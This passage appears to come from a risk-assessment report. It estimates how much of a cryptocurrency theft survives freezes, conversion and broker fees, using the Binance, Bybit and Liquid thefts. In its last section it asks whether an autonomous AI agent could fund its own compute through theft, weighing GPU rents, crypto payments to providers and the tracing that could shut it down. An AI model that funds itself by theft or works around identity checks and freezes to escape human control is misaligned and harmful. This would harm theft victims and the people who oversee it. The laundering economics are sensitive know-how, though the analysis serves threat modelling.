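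Tether described a faster response than TRM did, claiming to have frozen more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026). Tether may have measured from a later starting point, and it has a commercial reason to appear fast.

The thieves tried to get rid of their stablecoins before the issuers could freeze them. They exchanged about $325 million of USDT for ether at a poor price, and moved or sold roughly $400 million of other stablecoins. TRM, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimated that they ended up with about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether "beyond any issuer's reach".

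These figures allow a rough breakdown of the frozen share:

fraction frozen = part of the haul that someone can freeze × part of that caught in time

Frozen and escaped stablecoins together come to about $3.4 billion, or 54% of the $6.36 billion total. Issuers froze about 78% of those stablecoins, or about 42% of the total. Even if they had frozen every stablecoin, the thieves would have kept nearly half of what they stole. The true share of stablecoins could be a little higher than 54%, because Novaknown's list of escaped stablecoins may be incomplete.

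Later counts rose only slightly. On October 31, Binance put the amount "frozen or intercepted" at $2.85 billion, subject to reconciliation and price changes, according to The National's *Binance receives Abu Dhabi court order to 'freeze' assets after $6.3bn heist* (2026). That is 45% of TRM's total for the theft, or 44% of the $6.43 billion counted by Elliptic, another tracing firm. By November 23, the US Justice Department put the figure at more than $2.9 billion. The counts use different methods, but they suggest that more than three weeks of further work added no more than about 3% of the stolen money.

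### Frozen, seized and returned

Freezing stolen money keeps it from the thief but doesn't return it to the victim. Announcements often don't separate frozen money from returned money. Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea* reprints a Justice Department release whose $2.9 billion figure covers money that US authorities had helped in "freezing, seizing, and/or the return of".

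The FBI announced on November 12 that it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money, according to Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack* describes this more carefully as court permission to "seize or restrain" that amount, out of the $2.7 billion already frozen. More than $1.1 billion of it was USDC, which stayed at 36 addresses that the thieves were thought to control.

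On November 23, the department asked a court to order the forfeiture of that USDC. In a civil forfeiture case, the government claims the property itself as the proceeds of crime, and a judge decides who has a legitimate claim to it. If the government wins, Circle has agreed to issue it the same amount in new tokens. Thieves rarely come forward to object. In March 2026, a judge in Washington ordered the forfeiture of coins from an alleged North Korean theft, according to Mealey's *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean ‘Cryptocurrency Heist’* (2026). The order was a default judgment, which a court gives when nobody contests the case.

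Binance also went to court in Abu Dhabi, where its main regulator is. On November 18 (November 19 according to Khaleej Times), the court granted a worldwide freezing order against the unidentified thieves. The order covers up to $6.5 billion and a list of about 26,000 addresses that Binance's side can keep updating, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026).

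An order like this works through companies, so it can't stop someone who holds the key to a bitcoin address. Reuters' *UAE court orders freeze on crypto tokens stolen from Binance wallets* reports that 18 named firms, none of them accused of wrongdoing, must keep the tokens frozen and may not lend, swap or mix them. Tether was not one of the 18, and Binance was negotiating directly with it over new tokens. The order also helps with returns, because some issuers and exchanges want formal legal authority before they release anything.

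The court put off Binance's request for delivery of the frozen tokens until a hearing on December 1. That day, an administrator moved $27.8 million of frozen USD1 from the thieves' address to a Binance address, and Binance confirmed the next day that it had the money. Jeong calls this the first stolen money to return to the exchange in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*.

On December 2 it was unclear what the court had decided at the hearing, or whether its decision was related to the transfer. The November order already allowed such transfers by written agreement with Binance's lawyers, and neither World Liberty Financial nor BitGo, the company that issues USD1, had answered questions about which authority applied. Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* points out that the $27.8 million was already part of the frozen total, so adding it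 again would count it twice.

Five weeks after the theft, the thieves had lost about 45% of the money and Binance had recovered about 0.4%. The formula for the share kept uses the 45% figure.

Freezes can also lapse. After the July 2023 theft from the bridge Multichain, Circle froze about $63 million of USDC under a US warrant. Cryptonews' *Multichain Wins Ruling to Freeze $63M in Stolen USDC* reports that the Justice Department later dropped the warrant because it couldn't identify the hackers, which left Circle without a legal basis for the freeze. A New York court restored the freeze in October 2025 at the request of Multichain's liquidators, while a group of investors was suing for the same money. A thief therefore has some chance of getting frozen tokens back, but it is probably too small to matter in an estimate.

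Victims can wait even longer. Tether has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and returned about 1.2 billion (about 17%) to victims and the police. Excluding the recent Binance money, the share is about 22%. Some of the unreturned money has no victim waiting for it, such as the nearly $550 million of Iran-linked money that Tether froze in 2026 alone. But Bloomberg found that Tether had quoted some hacking victims fees of up to 20% for new tokens, according to CoinGape's *Tether Sought 20% Fee to Reissue Funds for Some Hack Victims*. CoinLab's *Tether sought 20% fees to return frozen USDT, Bloomberg says* (2026) names one victim, Bittok, which lost $50 million in 2020 and whose USDT is still frozen.

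### Why the share varies between thefts

The table compares six thefts by the share of the money that the thieves lost or gave up. The KuCoin and Bybit figures come from the exchanges' chief executives, who had an interest in reporting progress. Johnny Lyu gave KuCoin's figure in November 2020, and Ben Zhou gave Bybit's in April 2025.

| Theft | Amount stolen | Share lost or given up | How |
|---|---|---|---|
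| KuCoin, 2020 | About $280 million | 84% | Tracing, replaced token contracts and legal action |
| Multichain, 2023 | More than $210 million | About 30% | Circle froze $63 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | 3.84% | Freezes at services the money passed through |
| Balancer, November 2025 | $121 million | About 13% | Rescuers intercepted part of it |
| Liquid Network, September 2026 | $319 million | 85% | The attackers returned it |
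| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion | About 45% | Stablecoin issuers froze it |

The Multichain share is uncertain because Cryptonews also puts the theft at $125 million, which would raise the share to about 50%.

The type of asset explains most of the gap between Bybit and Binance. Almost everything Bybit lost was ether, so issuers could freeze little of it, however quickly they acted. KuCoin lost many tokens issued by small projects, and some of those projects could replace their contracts and make the stolen tokens worthless. A thief can swap stolen assets for another type, but has to do it before anyone notices the theft.

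Noticing a theft quickly matters most for stablecoins. Lyngaas reports that police who follow North Korean laundering usually have only minutes to seize anything, and that one such operation recovered $1 million of $100 million. *North Korean hackers steal record $1.5 billion in single crypto hack* (Lyngaas, 2025) reports that security experts helped recover about $43 million of the Bybit money, or 3%, within days. Zhou's figure two months later was less than one percentage point higher. Tether's *T3 FCU Freezes Nearly $9 Million Linked to Record-Breaking Bybit Hack* (2025) describes a freeze in late March that probably accounts for part of that increase.

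The third influence is whether the thief fears arrest. Nobody could have frozen the bitcoin stolen from the Liquid Network, yet the attackers returned about 3,400 of their 4,000 bitcoin the day after the theft. TRM Labs had labelled their addresses within a day. The attackers had offered to return money once the network's operators fixed the bug, and they may have meant to do so all along. Or they may have preferred $47 million and less determined pursuit to $319 million watched by the police of several countries. A thief who cares only about money would accept that trade if he otherwise expected to keep less than 15% of the money, but one who fears prison might accept it even if he expected to keep much more.

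Hackers under North Korea's protection have little reason to make such a deal. Bybit offered 10% of any recovered money to the security experts who helped recover it, not to the thieves. If a forecaster excludes state-backed thieves from the reference class, voluntary returns make up a larger share of losses, and one large return like Liquid's can change the average a lot. Liquid's attackers gave back $272 million, more than all smart contract exploits brought in during the first half of 2026.

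### Small thefts

Funds from small thefts are probably frozen less often, because fewer people are watching and the thief needs less time. The evidence is indirect, since the main tallies of stolen cryptocurrency don't break down the frozen share by theft size.

The amount stolen slowed the Binance thieves. They exchanged $325 million of USDT within four and a half hours of the theft's start, a rate of at least $1.2 million a minute. At that rate, a thief with the median haul of $219,000 could exchange it in about 11 seconds. Victims of personal wallet theft may not notice for days, and such thefts far outnumber attacks on businesses.

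Legal action also costs about the same however much was stolen. If a freezing order cost $50,000 in lawyers' fees and secured 40% of the stolen money, a victim who lost less than $125,000 would pay more in fees than the order secured.

Even victims of fairly large thefts can struggle in court. In Hong Kong, a person who reported the theft of about HK$112 million in cryptocurrency (roughly $14 million) traced some of it to a Binance hot wallet and obtained an order freezing the assets there. The court later lifted the order. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Hong Kong Court Discharges Proprietary Injunction Against Binance Hot Wallet* (2025) explains that the claimant had left out important facts, including Binance's explanation that the wallet pooled many customers' money. The court also refused to grant a new order, partly because the claimant, who lived abroad, had not shown that they could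 compensate Binance if the order turned out to be wrong. The law firm represented Binance and writes from its side, but most individuals would face the obstacles it describes. Binance, by contrast, obtained an order covering 26,000 addresses within three weeks of being robbed.

Some evidence points the other way. Tether reports helping US agencies freeze more than 3,590 wallets holding about $1.6 billion, an average of about $446,000. If that total includes the $1.5 billion from Binance, the other wallets average only about $28,000, so freezes would reach quite small amounts, though one wallet may hold money from many victims. The Justice Department's *United States uses civil asset forfeiture to recover nearly $1.7M for victims* describes a case in which prosecutors in Virginia won title to stablecoins from an investment scam and began returning them to the victim. Prosecutors announce their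 successes, so this case doesn't show how often people who lose small amounts recover anything.

A thief who takes a small amount and exchanges it quickly probably loses very little to freezes, perhaps about the same share as the Bybit thieves. A 5% loss on a $219,000 theft leaves $208,000 before conversion and cash-out, while Binance's 45% would leave $120,000. Choosing between these two shares changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7, much less than choosing between the median theft and the mean.

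## How much survives conversion and cash-out

About 55% of the money from the Binance theft and about 96% from the Bybit theft was never frozen by issuers or exchanges. A thief loses some of what remains when exchanging the coins for something a buyer wants, and more when selling that for ordinary money. The Binance thieves might end up with between a third and a half of the headline amount, measured at prices on the day of the theft. The largest uncertainty is the fee that cash-out brokers charge.

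### Traceable money at Bybit

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published three breakdowns of the stolen money in the two months after the theft. He divided it into funds investigators could still follow, funds that had "gone dark" (investigators had lost track of them), and frozen funds. The last column multiplies the dark share by his $1.4 billion total.

| Date in 2025 | Traceable | Gone dark | Frozen | Dark amount |
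|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 77% | 20% | 3% | $280 million |
| March 20 | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% | $106 million |
| April 21 | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% | $386 million |

The dark share fell by about 12 percentage points in March, probably because investigators learned more, since thieves have no reason to make their coins easier to follow. An analyst can sometimes match the coins that went into a mixer or exchange service with those that came out, or the service can hand over its records. Coins that were dark at the start of the month could therefore be traceable again two weeks later.

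The rise in April fits Ben Zhou's update of March 20, reproduced in Digital Money Box's *Bybit CEO Ben Zhou* (2025), in which he reported that the thieves had begun using bitcoin mixers. They had already converted 86% of the ether into 12,836 bitcoin, spread over 9,117 wallets, so most of the loot was still available to mix.

Victims may recover little even when a high share of the stolen coins is traceable. Without the private key, investigators have to wait until the coins reach a company that can refuse or freeze them, and the company has to recognize the coins in time. 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026) describes a case in Singapore where the warning came too late. A payment company took in bitcoin from a corporate customer, converted it into USDT and sent the USDT to the customer's other wallets. The company froze the account only after someone alerted it that one of the wallets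 was linked to the Lazarus Group.

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists may have found a much larger example. In November 2025 it reported that about $900 million of ether stolen by North Korea had reached five accounts at Binance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Evidence Suggests Binance Involved in Laundering Over 1 Trillion Won*. The journalists worked from transaction records, so the coins were evidently traceable, at least afterwards. The report is an allegation and doesn't establish what Binance knew at the time.

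The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), the group of countries that took over tracking North Korean sanctions evasion from a United Nations panel, gave the latest account of the Bybit money in October 2025. It reported that the thieves had likely cashed out all of it by September. In April, Zhou had still counted more than two thirds of the money, about $960 million, as traceable. If MSMT is right, traceability did almost nothing to keep the thieves from cashing out.

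MSMT attributes this finding to one of its member countries and doesn't publish the evidence behind it. "All" can't include the 4% that was frozen. The finding fits Elliptic's account, in which cash-out took several months, but a later count of unspent money from the 2025 hacks casts some doubt on the finding.

Of the funds in Zhou's breakdown, only the frozen ones reduce what the thieves can spend, so a forecaster shouldn't use the traceable or dark share to calculate the share kept. Treating the dark share as the share kept would have given 28% in April 2025 and only 8% a month earlier, when the thieves had lost almost nothing.

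### What conversion costs

The best measurement of conversion losses comes from the part of the Binance theft that took place on Tron, a blockchain where many people hold USDT. The Block reported that an analyst known as SomaXBT followed about $242 million there over the first two days. About $194 million left through bridges and exchange services, $26 million stayed on Tron, and the remaining $22 million, about 9% of the total, went to fees, slippage and price moves. If the thieves had not yet tried to convert the $26 million, they lost about 10% of what they converted. On one of the exchange services, fees and slippage alone took about 12%.

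Slippage is the loss a seller causes by pushing the price down. Many exchange services on blockchains hold a pool of two tokens and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If the pool holds x of a token and someone sells a further s, then, compared with the price before the sale,

fraction lost = s / (x + s)

Selling $219,000 of a token, the median theft in TRM's data, into a pool holding $20 million of it loses about 1%. Selling $2 million loses 9%, and selling $20 million loses half. Other traders soon bring the price back, so a seller who can wait loses less, but a thief racing against a freeze can't wait. Elliptic found that the Binance thieves exchanged about $786 million of stablecoins before the issuers could block the coins, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*.

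Blockworks' *Security firms track FTX exploiter through Bitcoin mixer* cites Elliptic's finding that the thief who took $477 million from FTX in 2022 lost $31 million almost at once when Tether froze his USDT. He also lost significant sums to slippage as he switched between tokens. About a year later, he was still laundering a large part of the money.

The 10% conversion loss measured on Tron probably overstates the loss on the whole Binance haul. About $1.48 billion of what the thieves took was already bitcoin, which is easy to sell and didn't have to be exchanged in a hurry. By Elliptic's totals, that leaves about $2.1 billion in other unfrozen assets. A 10% loss on those is $210 million, or about 6% of everything that escaped freezing.

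On the other hand, thieves often exchange coins more than once before selling them for cash, and each exchange adds a fee. Sales in the first hours after the theft may also have gone worse than the later ones on Tron. A range of 6% to 12% covers these possibilities reasonably well, and 10% is a cautious central estimate.

Some coins also take longer to sell than others. By November 6, the thieves had exchanged nearly all of the stolen Solana, worth about $96 million a few days earlier. They had exchanged only about $50 million of their XRP and still held $226 million worth. Three days later, they had sold about 150 million of the original 233 million XRP.

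### The Binance money three weeks after the theft

Elliptic puts the whole Binance theft at $6.43 billion. By its count, issuers and others froze $2.85 billion of that, leaving about $3.58 billion unfrozen.

| Date in 2026 | Still in addresses linked to the theft | Mixed through coinjoins | Cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 6 | $3.11 billion | Not given | "Negligible amount" |
| November 9 | About $3 billion | About $10 million | Probably negligible |
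| November 20 | About $2.35 billion | At least $247 million | Little evidence |

The first row comes from The Block, the second from Voice of America and the third from UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, which relays a CoinDesk report.

Elliptic also gave a mixing figure of $149 million between the second and third of these counts. Adding it to the $247 million would count the same money twice, because both are running totals of the stolen money that had passed through coinjoins. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that the $149 million covers everything since November 1, and that about 90% of it moved in the last four days of the period. The amount before those four days would then be about 230 bitcoin, which is consistent with the 130 or so that Elliptic had counted by November 9. The latest total is about 7%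 of the money that escaped freezing.

The amount in linked addresses fell by about $760 million between November 6 and November 20. Most of that drop probably came from falling coin prices, not from cashing out. Each bitcoin in Elliptic's figures was worth about $75,000 on November 9. CoinLab reports 2,310 coins worth $149 million, or about $64,500 each, which is 14% less. If everything in the linked addresses fell by 14%, that explains about $435 million of the drop. Mixing probably removed about another $240 million. Errors in these rough prices could easily explain the remaining drop of less than $100 million.

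The same caution applies to the first count. On November 6, Elliptic's frozen and linked amounts totaled $470 million less than the amount stolen, and it was unclear whether lower prices or cash-outs explained the gap. Bitcoin had fallen about 7% since the theft. If all the unfrozen money had lost that much value, it would explain roughly $250 million of the gap, and conversion losses would explain some of the rest.

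Elliptic thinks the North Korean hackers still controlled most of the money on November 20. Its co-founder Tom Robinson noticed that activity had become concentrated at particular hours of the day. This could mean the hackers were handing coins to launderers in China, though he considered the timing inconclusive.

If a handover has begun, the blockchain might not show when the hackers get paid. A broker who buys stolen coins pays by bank transfer or in cash, and neither appears on a blockchain. The coins may then sit in the same addresses for months while the broker looks for a buyer. "Little evidence of cash-out" is therefore a good sign that the coins haven't reached an exchange, but a weaker sign that nobody has paid for them.

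### How long cash-out takes

NDTV Profit's *North Korea Sets Record With $2 Billion Crypto Theft In 2025* reports Chainalysis's finding that North Korean groups take about 45 days to launder the money from a major theft. According to BeInCrypto's description of Chainalysis's account, most of the conversion into ordinary money happens between day 20 and day 45. Little had been cashed out by November 20, which was day 22 of the Binance case. The usual pattern would predict this, and it is weak evidence of whether the thieves will eventually succeed.

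The 45-day figure describes a typical case, and the largest thefts take longer. According to Elliptic, the Bybit thieves laundered about 499,000 ether (a count that probably includes related tokens) in only ten days but took several months to turn the proceeds into cash. MSMT's date of September 2025 would put the cash-out at about six or seven months. If the Binance thieves took equally long, they would finish around the middle of 2027, though they have more than twice as much money to move.

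Finding buyers for a billion dollars of stolen coins takes much longer than moving the coins between addresses, which requires little more than software. Elliptic thinks ordinary scripts did most of the moving at Binance. MSMT reports that by April 2025 one Hong Kong broker had helped cash out more than $100 million of the Bybit money. A Russia-based broker cashed out at least $60 million, including some Bybit money. At the Hong Kong broker's pace, cashing out $1.4 billion in the same two months would have required about 14 such brokers. MSMT thinks the size of the theft probably forced North Korea to use more middlemen than usual.

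TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* describes North Korea as outsourcing its laundering to a network of Chinese brokers and underground banks. Chainalysis's Andrew Fierman also told The Record that such networks are a regular part of the cycle. They handle a lot of money from other crimes too. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis's estimate that Chinese-language networks processed $16.1 billion of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, or about $1.3 billion a month and a fifth of the worldwide total. At that rate, these networks would need nearly two months to process the $2.35 billion still in addresses linked to the Binance theft, even if they dropped all their other customers.

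North Korea sometimes holds stolen coins for years. 38 North cites a blockchain analytics company's finding that in 2022 the country had $170 million in stolen coins it had not yet laundered, some dating back to 2017. The analysts could see that the coins hadn't moved, but not whether the thieves were deliberately keeping them in reserve or had trouble laundering them.

Other thieves also leave a lot unspent. Global Ledger (2026) examined 255 hacks from 2025 and found that about half of the stolen value, $1.97 billion, remained unspent, while victims got back about 7%. This is hard to reconcile with MSMT's account of Bybit. Global Ledger's figures imply that roughly $3.9 billion was stolen in total, so if the thieves had cashed out all of the Bybit money, about 80% of everything else stolen that year would have to be unspent. Global Ledger may be counting coins as unspent after a broker has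 paid for them, or MSMT's source may have been too quick to say that everything was gone. The half that Global Ledger calls unspent shouldn't be treated as lost in the formula, because the thief may still spend it later.

### What brokers charge

MSMT says that a broker keeps "a cut" of the stolen coins and supplies ordinary money in return. 38 North describes the same deal as buying the coins at a discount. Neither gives a percentage, so the estimate below uses assumed fees of 5% at the low end, 15% in the middle and 30% at the high end.

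The fee has to cover the broker's own risk. A broker who expects to lose one purchase in ten to a freeze or a seizure needs a discount of at least 10% to cover those losses, before paying his staff or making a profit. 38 North describes a case in which Argentine authorities seized about $15 million in cash from a Russian man who had converted stolen coins for North Korean hackers and other criminals.

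The risk of arrest appears to be lower in China, where most of the known brokers work. MSMT's member countries say they have given China names, photographs and bank details of suspected brokers on several occasions since 2023. China did not indicate that it had acted on them. A broker who doesn't expect to be arrested can charge less, particularly if he has many competitors. Chainalysis counted nearly 1,800 active wallets in these Chinese-language networks in 2025, up from a handful a few years earlier.

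A very large theft probably pushes the fee up. If the sellers have as much to sell as the whole market handles in two months, the brokers still willing to buy can ask for a bigger discount. The coins stolen from Binance are also unusually well known, because the FBI published hundreds of the thieves' addresses within days. For both reasons, the upper half of the range is plausible for Binance, and a lower figure is more plausible for a theft nobody is watching.

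A thief who can buy what he wants directly with the coins avoids the fee. MSMT lists several North Korean attempts at this. In 2024, a North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel in USDT, and in 2025 a procurement agent intended to buy an armored vehicle worth nearly $1 million the same way. MSMT doesn't say that either purchase went through, and the sums are tiny compared with $1.4 billion. The buyer's USDT can also be frozen until he spends it. 38 North still expects North Korea to do more of this, partly to avoid the trouble of cashing out.

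### The share kept at Binance

The share kept is the product of the fractions left after freezes, conversion and the broker's fee. The table applies this formula to Elliptic's total of $6.43 billion. The frozen share ranges from 44% to 46% because the Justice Department's later count was slightly higher than Elliptic's.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frozen | 54% | 56% | 56% |
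| Left after conversion | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Left after the broker's fee (assumed) | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Share kept | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| Net of these losses | $2.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $3.2 billion |

The brokers' fee affects the estimate more than the conversion loss does. Varying the fee across its range moves the middle estimate from 35% to 48%, while varying the conversion loss across its range moves it only from 42% to 45%. A reliable figure for what brokers charge would narrow the estimate more than any further work on tracing.

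The low column assumes that everything goes badly and the high column that everything goes well, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle than to either. The terms also affect one another. For example, a thief who sells stablecoins quickly at a bad price accepts a larger conversion loss to avoid a larger freeze.

Under the same middle assumptions, the Bybit thieves would keep a larger share, about 73% (0.96 × 0.90 × 0.85), because so little of the money was frozen. That would be nearly $1.1 billion of the $1.46 billion taken. The Binance thieves took 4.4 times as much as the Bybit thieves, but on these assumptions they would keep only about 2.6 times as much.

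All of these figures value the coins at the time of the theft, and the thieves will sell them at whatever price they fetch later. To allow for this:

share kept at sale prices = share kept × (price at sale ÷ price at theft)

Elliptic's count of the bitcoin stolen from Binance implies a price of about $81,000 per coin at the time of the theft. CoinLab's figures imply that the price fell 20%, to $64,500, within about three weeks. If the thieves sold everything after such a fall, the low, middle and high estimates would drop to 27%, 34% and 40%. These lower estimates count a small part of the loss twice, because the Tron measurement already includes some price moves.

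Prices can also rise. Frances's largest one-month gain after a big hack was about 20%, and a gain of that size would raise the middle estimate to 51%. Waiting therefore makes the outcome less certain, but not necessarily worse. A thief could avoid the price risk by holding stablecoins, but their issuers can freeze them.

Delay also gives issuers and exchanges more time to freeze the money, though at Bybit the frozen share barely rose. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting seven months for the last of the money would reduce its value by about 5%. A long wait gives governments time to shut down the services a thief depends on, too. In October 2025, the United States cut the Cambodian company Huione Group off from its financial system, partly because it had received at least $37.6 million from North Korean thefts. A government with a large reserve can accept these losses and risks, but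 a thief who needs the money this month has to take the price on offer.

### Smaller thefts

Someone who steals less probably keeps a larger share. The earlier estimate was that freezes would take about 5% of a median theft of $219,000. Slippage would be small if the stolen tokens are widely traded, so a conversion loss of 3% is reasonable. With a 15% fee, the thief keeps 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.85, or 78%, which is about $172,000. With a 30% fee, the thief keeps about $141,000. None of these three rates was measured on small thefts, and a thief holding an obscure token might lose far more when selling it.

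These estimates also assume that the thief can launder the money at all. In March 2024, someone stole about $62.5 million in ether from Munchables, a game on a blockchain called Blast. MSMT, using information from Chainalysis, attributes the theft to probable North Korean IT workers, one of whom worked for the project as a developer. The thieves cashed out $6,220, about one ten-thousandth of the total. They returned the rest the next day after talking to the creator of Blast.

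The thieves had trouble getting the money off the Blast blockchain. Blast's own bridge had a 14-day waiting period. Faster bridges run by other companies accepted at most 3 ether at a time, so moving all 17,414 ether would have taken about 5,800 transfers. MSMT concludes that the thieves were better at writing smart contracts than at laundering, and that this probably contributed to their decision to return the money.

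Munchables is a reason to be careful with any average for the share thieves keep. In the Bybit and Binance thefts, an experienced group had prepared for conversion and cash-out. If nine of ten thieves each keep 78% of equal hauls and the other keeps nothing, the average falls to 70%. If half can't launder the money and keep nothing, it falls to 39%. How often thieves fail at this stage is unknown, but failure is probably most common among those who are good with code and have never had to find a broker.

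## What the record implies for an agent that pays its own way

A thief who takes $219,000, the median theft in early 2026, might keep about $172,000 after freezes, conversion and a broker's fee. An AI agent acting without human backing would spend most of that on computing. At late 2026 prices, the money would pay for the hardware that a leading open-weight model needs for about three months.

### What one running copy costs

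The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. These models are the easiest to price because the people who run them publish what hardware they use. They are also fairly capable. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, more than any other open-weight model and five points above Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash.

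The hardware needs of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are especially well documented. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory at four bits each. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a program for running models, K3 "can barely fit" on a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs. With the B200, which has less memory, it needs at least 16.

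Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, has charged $9.50 an hour for a B300 and $8.50 for a B200 since October 1, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Running one copy of K3 for a year therefore costs

8 GPUs × $9.50 × 8,760 hours = $665,760

or about $1,800 a day. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use, according to the hosting company Northflank, but that advice is for businesses with many customers. A single agent could manage with far fewer.

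Other sellers charge less than Nebius. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers paid $2.74 an hour for the older H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53 and Nebius asked $4.50. If B300s sold at the same discount to Nebius's price, the server would cost about $405,000 a year. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists B300s from $3.51 an hour, or $246,000 a year for the server. That is a lower bound, since the cheapest listed chips may not come in groups of eight or stay available all year.

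An agent could also pay to use a model that somebody else runs. Companies charge for this by the token, which here means a fragment of a word, not a crypto asset. The vLLM team measured 118 tokens a second for a single user of K3. An agent writing at that speed all year would produce 3.7 billion tokens. Assuming it also read ten tokens for every one it wrote, it would pay about $7,800 a year for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or $112,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, at the prices in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

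| How the agent runs | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s, Nebius's price | $1.19 million |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s, Nebius's price | $666,000 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s, lowest listed price | $246,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, run by another company | $112,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run by another company | $7,800 |

The hosted models are much cheaper because each server handles many customers at once. But the company running the model can see what the agent asks it to do and can close the account, so an agent that relies on a hosted model is not very independent.

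Owning the hardware is cheap too. Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory and runs on four Mac Studio computers costing roughly $38,000 in total, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). That is about three weeks' rent for the eight B300s. But someone has to receive the computers and plug them in, so this would suit an agent with a human helper.

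By late October 2026, renting an H200 GPU cost 160% more than in January and renting a B200 cost 120% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that early in the year, on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out and customers who had some would not give them up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* mentions falling prices in some regions, so the rise may be ending.

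### What a theft would pay for

The table compares the rent on eight B300s with the profit from the 2025 scan of 2,849 new contracts and with the median and mean thefts by humans in the first half of 2026, after laundering.

| Income | Amount kept | Lasts at $666,000 a year | Lasts at $246,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 scan | $218 | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| Median theft | $172,000 | 94 days | 8 months |
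| Mean theft, excluding North Korea | $1.3 million | 2 years | 5 years |
| Mean theft, all thieves | $2.0 million to $3.7 million | 3 to 5.5 years | 8 to 15 years |

The third row is based on a mean of $1.7 million and the assumption that thieves keep 78%, as in the estimate for small thefts. The last row applies a range of 43% to 78% to the overall mean of $4.7 million, because issuers freeze more of the money from some large thefts.

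The $218 slightly understates what the scan was worth to an agent that rents its own server. Xiao and colleagues subtracted the $3,476 they paid to use GPT-5, which an agent running its own model would not have to pay. The full $3,694 would cover two days' rent, so the agent would have to finish the scan in two days to break even. The benchmark allowed an hour per contract. If every run took the full hour, the agent would need to work on about 59 contracts at once, and a server that barely holds the model has little memory left for that.

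On these figures, an agent could not have supported itself by scanning new tokens on one blockchain with the models of late 2025. A single median theft would have covered its costs for about three months, so it would have needed about four a year. TRM recorded 207 incidents in six months, or about 414 a year at that rate, so four would be about 1% of all recorded thefts. That is a large share for one thief, although CertiK attributes 79 incidents in 2025 to North Korea.

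Exploits worth a few thousand dollars differ from thefts worth $219,000 mainly in how much money the victims hold. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between code complexity and exploit profit, which depended mostly on how much money the contract held at the time. An agent that finds many flaws in nearly empty contracts therefore earns little, and contracts that hold a lot of money attract more auditors and more thieves.

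### Buying computing with stolen coins

The median estimate includes a 15% broker fee, which an agent might avoid by buying computing directly. Some smaller GPU rental companies accept cryptocurrency, usually through a payment company, while the largest cloud providers normally bill a card or bank account.

Identity checks can come at several points in such a purchase. The rental company may want to know who is behind a large order, and its sales staff would probably want to meet a customer spending $55,000 a month. The payment company may check the payer. The exchange where either company sells the coins may check their origin. Marino and Juels count all the places where people swap coins for ordinary money, goods or services among the points where authorities can exert some control. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models failed a simulated bank identity check, though newer ones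 may do better.

If a provider did accept the coins, the agent would keep about 92% of a median theft, or $202,000, instead of 78%. This would pay for 111 days instead of 94. But the provider would then take on the broker's risk of a freeze or seizure. A provider that has lost money this way may refuse coins or charge more for accepting them, and a surcharge of 15% would cancel nearly all the saving.

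Spending the coins slowly also puts their value at risk. An issuer can freeze stablecoins at any time during the 111 days the agent takes to spend them. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, but they can lose a fifth of their value in a month. Paying for everything in advance would avoid both problems, but the provider would then have the money and could close the account.

Tracing is a bigger danger for the agent than for a human thief. A human who sells stolen coins to a broker gets cash, and the coins then lead investigators to the broker. If the agent pays a computing provider with stolen coins, they lead investigators to the company that runs its machines. Investigators can ask that company to shut down the agent's server without needing a private key. So traceability, which did little to stop the Bybit thieves from cashing out, could stop an agent that pays for computing from the address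 that holds its stolen coins.

### Advantages that human thieves have

North Korea protects its hackers from arrest, and nobody would do that for an unsponsored agent. That protection probably matters most for the largest thefts. The table already leaves out North Korean groups, which lowers the mean from $4.7 million to about $1.7 million but hardly changes the median. Prison also has no direct equivalent for a program, so an agent might not respond to the pressure that may have persuaded the Liquid Network's attackers to return most of what they took. It could still lose its machines, and a copy without a human owner has nobody to argue on its behalf.

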